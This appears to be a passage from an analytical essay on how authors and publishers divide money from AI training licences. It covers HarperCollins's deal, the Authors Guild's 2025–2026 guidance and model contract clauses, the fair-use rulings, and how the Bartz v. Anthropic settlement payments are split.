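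HarperCollins defended the equal split by pointing to the work of brokering the deal and preparing the files. This argument has some merit, because a technology company that wants thousands of books is unlikely to negotiate with thousands of authors, and without the publisher there might have been no fee to divide. The Guild recognised the time and money that HarperCollins was spending, and its formula allows for a publisher that initiates a deal. But HarperCollins did not publish its costs or the total value of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether $2,500 a title was a fair return for the work. Much of that work, such as negotiating the licence, would cost about the same for a hundred books as for a thousand, yet the publisher takes half of every fee however many books are included.

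The Guild criticised unnamed academic presses for offering authors "a mere 25 percent", which it said left authors with most of the risk and little of the benefit. Cambridge University Press, which the Guild had commended in November for seeking permission, pays 20%, or $1,000 on a $5,000 fee, which is evidently far below the Guild's standard on pay.

The Association of American Literary Agents worried that the first split would become the usual one. In an alert to members, it recalled the early days of ebooks and "a royalty that quickly became industry standard", which was 25% of the publisher's net receipts. George had hoped to publish her ebook with HarperCollins at the 50% royalty Open Road was offering, but HarperCollins would not go above 25%. The association told agents to consider what a publisher should earn for administering training rights before handing over those rights.

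Rasenberger's assurance that the deal set no precedent only partly answers this. The amendment may leave an author's other rights untouched, but the next publisher can still offer the same price and split. In *HarperCollins and AI*, Philip Jones, editor of The Bookseller, wrote that other publishers would probably follow the pattern an early mover set. He also thought HarperCollins could hardly be blamed for delivering the kind of deal the industry had asked for. The Guild did not give way on the split, and it later recommended that authors take 75 or 80% for training-only licences.

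### How many authors accepted

The only known count of authors who accepted is the "several hundred authors" mentioned in the email to Kibblesmith. This is weak evidence because the email predates the deal becoming public and was meant to persuade him to sign. If 500 authors had each licensed one title, the technology company would have paid $2.5 million, a small fraction of the $75 million that Informa expected from its AI partnerships in 2024.

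HarperCollins does not appear to have published a later count of participating authors or books. Its chief digital officer, Chantal Restivo-Alessi, was still arguing for legal licensing in September 2025 at an online meeting of the Frankfurt Book Fair, but Publishers Weekly's account of the discussion doesn't include a count.

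## 2025 and 2026: contract clauses, licensing platforms and the Anthropic settlement

HarperCollins authors could only accept or decline the publisher's terms. The Guild also wanted authors to be able to license books without waiting for a publisher to find a buyer, and it partnered with Created by Humans, a start-up that runs an online marketplace for AI rights in books. The Guild said the partnership would help authors "control, manage, and monetize their content", according to *AI 101 Series, 6*, a guide from CLMP, an association of small literary publishers.

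The marketplace offers part of what the Guild hoped in 2023 to get from collective licensing. The Guild cannot negotiate prices for its members, but on a platform each author accepts or rejects a price individually. The Authors Guild says the platforms it has spoken to base their recommended price ranges on econometric models rather than on AI companies' offers. The platforms keep a small fee from each sale.

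In Publishers Weekly's *Book Biz to Big Tech Pay Up Then We Can Make Up* (2025), Mary Rasenberger explained why the Guild chose Created by Humans as its partner. "It was the first out there," she said, and its people had been willing to hear the Guild's views. She holds an advisory seat at the company. The seat gives the Guild some influence over terms that authors could not change in the HarperCollins deal. But it also creates a conflict of interest, even if the seat is unpaid, because the company earns money only when authors license their books, and many authors ask the Guild whether they should. In its licensing guidance, the Guild discloses the partnership but not Rasenberger's seat, which it should also disclose.

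### The guidance of November 2025

The Guild revised that guidance on November 4, 2025. It said authors should decide title by title whether to license their books, and for which uses. They might allow training but not use in a model's output, or allow only certain kinds of RAG. The Guild wants authors to have the final say "even where the rights might belong to the publisher", including academics who have assigned their copyright. As in 2024, its claim about those contracts is an ethical one. The Guild adds that some academics might not have signed had they known about AI.

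The Guild recommended an 80/20 or 75/25 split in the author's favour for training-only licences in which the publisher supplies the final text file, comparing it to the splits for translation and foreign rights. It uses "training-only" to mean that the AI company must block any use of the book in outputs, which is much stricter than HarperCollins's limits on verbatim copying. The Guild suggests that a licence could also forbid summaries, outlines for sequels and imitations of the author's style, which copyright does not protect.

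The Guild also conceded that under most contracts publishers already hold rights to some output uses, such as summaries, abridgements and personalised editions. RAG systems that summarise or quote a book involve rights that fall "more squarely within the publisher's subsidiary rights". This follows from the Guild's 2024 argument that subsidiary rights cover forms of a book that people can read, since a reader can read a summary. But it leaves authors with their strongest claim over training, which readers never see. The Guild also acknowledged that author and publisher may both have to approve AI uses of a book still in print, which makes its claim that authors own the training right less useful in practice.

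The Guild told members who feared that licensing would bring more machine-written books that it would bring fewer, because rightsholders could then restrict outputs. It pointed to music, where licensed services eventually drew listeners away from piracy. The comparison is weak because a listener who wants a particular song needs that recording, while a developer can train a model to write thrillers without any particular thriller. An author's licence also restricts only the company that signs it, and only for that author's books. When the Authors Guild announced its new contract clauses in 2026, it said the flood of AI books "inevitably lowers" what a book can earn, and presented licensing as a way to replace some of the lost income.

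### The 2026 model clauses

Authors and agents can choose among those clauses when they negotiate a contract or amend an old one. The first is a default ban, under which the publisher gets no right to use the book, or to let others use it, for training generative AI or "for use in any AI outputs" unless the contract expressly provides otherwise. This extends the 2023 no-training clause to AI outputs. The Authors Guild advises authors to put the ban in every trade contract. Authors who sign away the whole copyright need a different clause that expressly reserves the AI rights. If the publisher agrees to it, that clause would remove the weakness in the Guild's case against Taylor & Francis for future academic contracts.

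A second clause lets the author grant particular AI rights, each with its own split. The author keeps the rights to any use that the contract does not list or that the author crosses out. The Guild calls its percentages "merely suggestive".

| AI use | Author's share | Publisher's share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training only | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| RAG | 50% | 50% |
| Summary of the book | 50% | 50% |
| Enhanced book, or chat with the book | 50% | 50% |
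| Chat with a character | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| Fan fiction | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| Chat with several of the author's books | 80–90% | 10–20% |

From the third row down, the grant covers only personal, non-commercial use by readers. The Guild proposes an equal split for uses that resemble ones publishers already license, and 80 to 90% for the author where the publisher acts more like an agent. The author's proposed share for training has risen from 75 to 85% in 2024 to 80 to 90%, which would be $4,000 to $4,500 of a $5,000 fee.

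In 2024 the Guild argued that training was not a subsidiary right, yet its clause now offers training as one. The two positions are compatible because the earlier argument was about what authors had granted in contracts that never mentioned training, while the new clause lets authors grant the right openly, at an agreed price. The default ban begins "For avoidance of doubt", which makes it harder for a publisher to argue that older contracts without such a ban must have included the right. Listing AI rights among the subsidiary rights does carry a commercial risk, because a publisher can ask for the whole list as part of the deal, and a first-time novelist may not feel able to cross anything out.

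The clause requiring the author's approval of each deal is also optional. An author who grants the training right without it agrees in advance to any buyer the publisher finds. The clause requires the publisher to get written consent before each sublicence and to give at least fifteen business days' notice of its terms. This would largely answer Robert Gottlieb's complaint about unnamed buyers, though the clause does not expressly require the publisher to name the buyer. Flow-through is optional too, and the author must add wording that entitles them to payment within thirty days.

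Some of the drafting is loose. The Guild's introduction gives "chat with this book" as an example of RAG, but its table lists the two separately. If an author grants RAG and crosses out chatting, the parties could disagree about what the publisher may sell. The training entry also does not repeat the November requirement that the AI company block outputs. The author keeps the output rights, but the clause does not require the publisher to include a block in its licence with the AI company. Authors who want one would have to insist on it when they approve the deal.

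The business writer Josh Bernoff recommends most of the clauses but objects to the equal splits. In *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, he says a fair share for the author would be about 80% of the revenue from RAG, summaries and book chat, and he regrets that the Guild's figures will probably become a benchmark. He expects chatbots built from single books to become a standard format alongside ebooks and audiobooks. If he is right, the Guild has accepted half the revenue from the larger market while asking for 80 to 90% from a smaller one. The equal split is easier to defend when the publisher produces and sells the AI edition than when it only passes on a file.

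### Manuscripts, chatbots and "regular practice"

*Author editor relationships in the age of AI* (2026) cites a spring 2026 report in The Bookseller that editors had been uploading confidential manuscripts to OpenAI's software to get summaries. The essay also cites an earlier Bookseller investigation in which 68% of industry respondents said their company had a policy on generative AI. Editors may not follow these policies, which may also permit uses that an author would forbid.

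In *Publishers Are Feeding Your Manuscript to ChatGPT*, Whitmore reports Umair Kazi as saying that publishers had begun adding standard contract language that permits AI use "in their regular practice" without specifying what that covers. Whitmore quotes only those four words and names no source for them, so they are poor evidence of exactly what Kazi said. Whitmore then contrasts spelling checks with giving a chatbot a novelist's first chapter, but it is unclear whether the contrast comes from Kazi.

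The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the Guild's own default ban. That clause lets publishers use a book without consent in internal AI tools "in the normal course" of their operations, "including but not limited to" marketing, advertising and searchability. In its press release, the Guild calls this a narrow exception for routine marketing functions, but the wording is broader. The Guild tells authors that they will probably have to allow internal use and should keep the exception tight. Its model wording relies on two further clauses about manuscripts to do this.

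The Authors Guild (2026) published the first version of those clauses in a statement on April 16, 2026, warning that uploading a manuscript without permission may violate the author's copyright or privacy. It proposed that publishers get written permission before putting a manuscript into a consumer chatbot, use AI to edit only spelling and grammar, and warrant that AI had created none of the changes they suggested to text or art. In the later model clauses, the Guild dropped that warranty and barred only AI that would "substantially edit" a manuscript. It also strengthened the rule on training by requiring publishers with permission to upload a manuscript to "ensure" that AI companies do not train on it.

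It is less clear whether publishers accept any of this. In *Authors Guild adds a new AI clause to their model contract*, Jane Friedman had not yet heard whether authors or agents had succeeded with the April clause. The A.V. Club's *Read This* recounts that by October, bestselling authors were complaining anonymously to Wired that Big Five publishers had forced AI tools into the editorial process and that the tools had invented quotations. If bestselling authors cannot keep AI out of the editing of their books, a model clause will do little for writers with less leverage.

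### Bargaining after the fair use rulings

All these terms depend on somebody paying for a licence. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' suit against Anthropic that training on books without permission was fair use if the company had acquired them legally, but he did not excuse its use of pirate libraries. Two days later, in a separate suit, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented, though he expected training without permission to be illegal in many other cases.

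Alsup's ruling gives developers a cheap alternative to a licence, because he also accepted Anthropic's buying and scanning of millions of printed books. If a copy costs $30, HarperCollins's fee was more than 160 times the price of the book. Authors who refuse a training licence can no longer be confident that refusing will keep their books out of a model.

As the Guild explains in its guide to the case, however, the ruling on training binds only the three named plaintiffs, and other courts may disagree. A cautious company may still pay to avoid that risk, or to get clean files and descriptive data. The plaintiffs also did not claim that Anthropic's models had given users infringing copies, so a company that wants to show readers long passages cannot rely on Alsup's decision. The rulings therefore hurt authors more in the market for training, where the Guild asks for the largest share, than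 in the market for quoting and summarising books, where it has conceded half.

Sales figures don't show how much bargaining power publishers have lost. Wiley's AI income rose in fiscal 2026, but much of it may have come from deals negotiated before the rulings. Taylor & Francis had no new one-off contracts in early 2026, but that may only be because its best customers had already bought the archive.

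### How the Anthropic settlement divides the money

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers past copying and does not license any future use. Authors also keep any claims they have over the output of Anthropic's models, according to the *Bartz et al v Anthropic PBC notice*. Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports, and the payment per book is roughly $3,150 after costs.

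For trade and university press books, the author and the publisher each get half by default. A trade author on this split receives about $1,575. At the 85% that the Guild had called fair for some licences, the author would have received nearly $2,700. Either party may claim a different share if the contract supports it, and authors who have recovered all their rights get the whole amount. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* tells authors that they must file their own claims because a publisher cannot file for them.

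Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals, says in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* that publishers can share in the money even if authors never granted them training rights, because the settlement is about piracy. The class consists of people and companies with an interest in the exclusive right to reproduce the books. A publisher with a current exclusive licence holds that right, and an author who earns royalties from it has an interest as a beneficial owner. The Guild, which did extensive unpaid work on the claims process, could therefore accept equal shares without giving up its claim that training rights belong to authors.

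Publishers may still find the reasoning useful. Training also requires copying, so a publisher could argue that its exclusive right to reproduce a book covers those copies. The Guild can reply that the pirated files were ebooks, a format authors had licensed to publishers, and that copying a text into a training dataset is a different use. The settlement does not resolve that question.

Academic authors did better in the settlement than in many licensing deals. A university press author who assigned the copyright but still earns royalties gets half of the award by default, compared with the 20% that Cambridge pays on AI licences. Textbooks and professional books from educational publishers have no default split, because their contracts contain no standard one for such awards. The author and publisher each state the share they believe the contract supports, and a court-appointed special master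 decides any dispute they cannot resolve.

Many textbook publishers claimed 85 to 95% of the settlement payment for a book, according to a letter to the court from Kim Pawlak, who directs the Textbook and Academic Authors Association. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports her complaint that authors must argue from contracts of twenty pages or more that do not mention AI or class settlements. An author would then receive about $160 to $470 a book, and a lawyer would probably cost more than that. The publishers may be basing their claims on textbook royalties, which are commonly 10 to 15% of sales. But royalty rates reflect publishers' costs of producing and selling books, and publishers had no such costs in earning the settlement money. Educational authors make up about a quarter of the class.

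On September 18, 2026, the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to give up their settlement claims on books long out of print and to pay authors whose books were left out of the settlement because the publisher had not registered the copyright. It repeated both requests with other writers' groups on October 1 in *Author Organizations Urge Publishers to Relinquish Anthropic Settlement Claims* (Authors Guild, 2026). The first request includes out-of-print books whose rights never returned to the author. Because the publisher still legally owns those rights, this is an appeal to fairness, and a reasonable one when a company has stopped selling a book and would now collect half the award for it.

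The demand over registration has firmer support. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time were eligible for the settlement, and some contracts required the publisher to register the book. If the publisher failed to do so, the author may have a claim for breach of contract. The Guild had surveyed authors about the problem and published the results in August. Macmillan offered to cover its authors' losses, and the Guild urged other publishers to do the same. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* points out that even a willing publisher has to establish that Anthropic downloaded the book, and only one of the two pirate datasets appears to be public.

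The first payments were due in the week of November 23, at $2,203.56 a book, or about 70% of the total. Authors in a genuine dispute with their publisher have to wait, which gives those who need the money a reason to settle for less.

### Publisher deals since 2025

Publishers, like the Guild, now both sue AI companies and do business with them. Publishers have filed about ten coordinated suits, and authors have filed at least fifteen, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), which quotes Publishers Weekly's "Publishing's AI Reckoning" at length. Wiley works with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and with companies such as Perplexity and OpenEvidence, whose products use sources to answer users' questions.

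In 2026 Google announced a partnership with six publishers, including Penguin Random House, Macmillan, Bloomsbury and Johns Hopkins University Press. Readers of Google Play ebooks will be able to ask questions about a book and turn it into quizzes or slideshows. Two of the Big Five are therefore in a public AI partnership, but it differs in kind from HarperCollins's. Google's feature works with the text of the ebook someone is reading, which closely resembles the "chat with the book" right in the Guild's table.

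The Guild's chief executive called the partnership "a positive step forward in the legitimized use of books" that would benefit readers, publishers and authors. Her approval fits the Guild's concession that publishers already hold some rights over what readers see, but it fits less well with the model clauses' advice that authors should expressly negotiate "any and all grants of AI rights". Most of the books in Google's store predate those clauses, so few of their contracts can contain such a grant. Slashdot doesn't mention a share for authors or a way for them to keep their books out.
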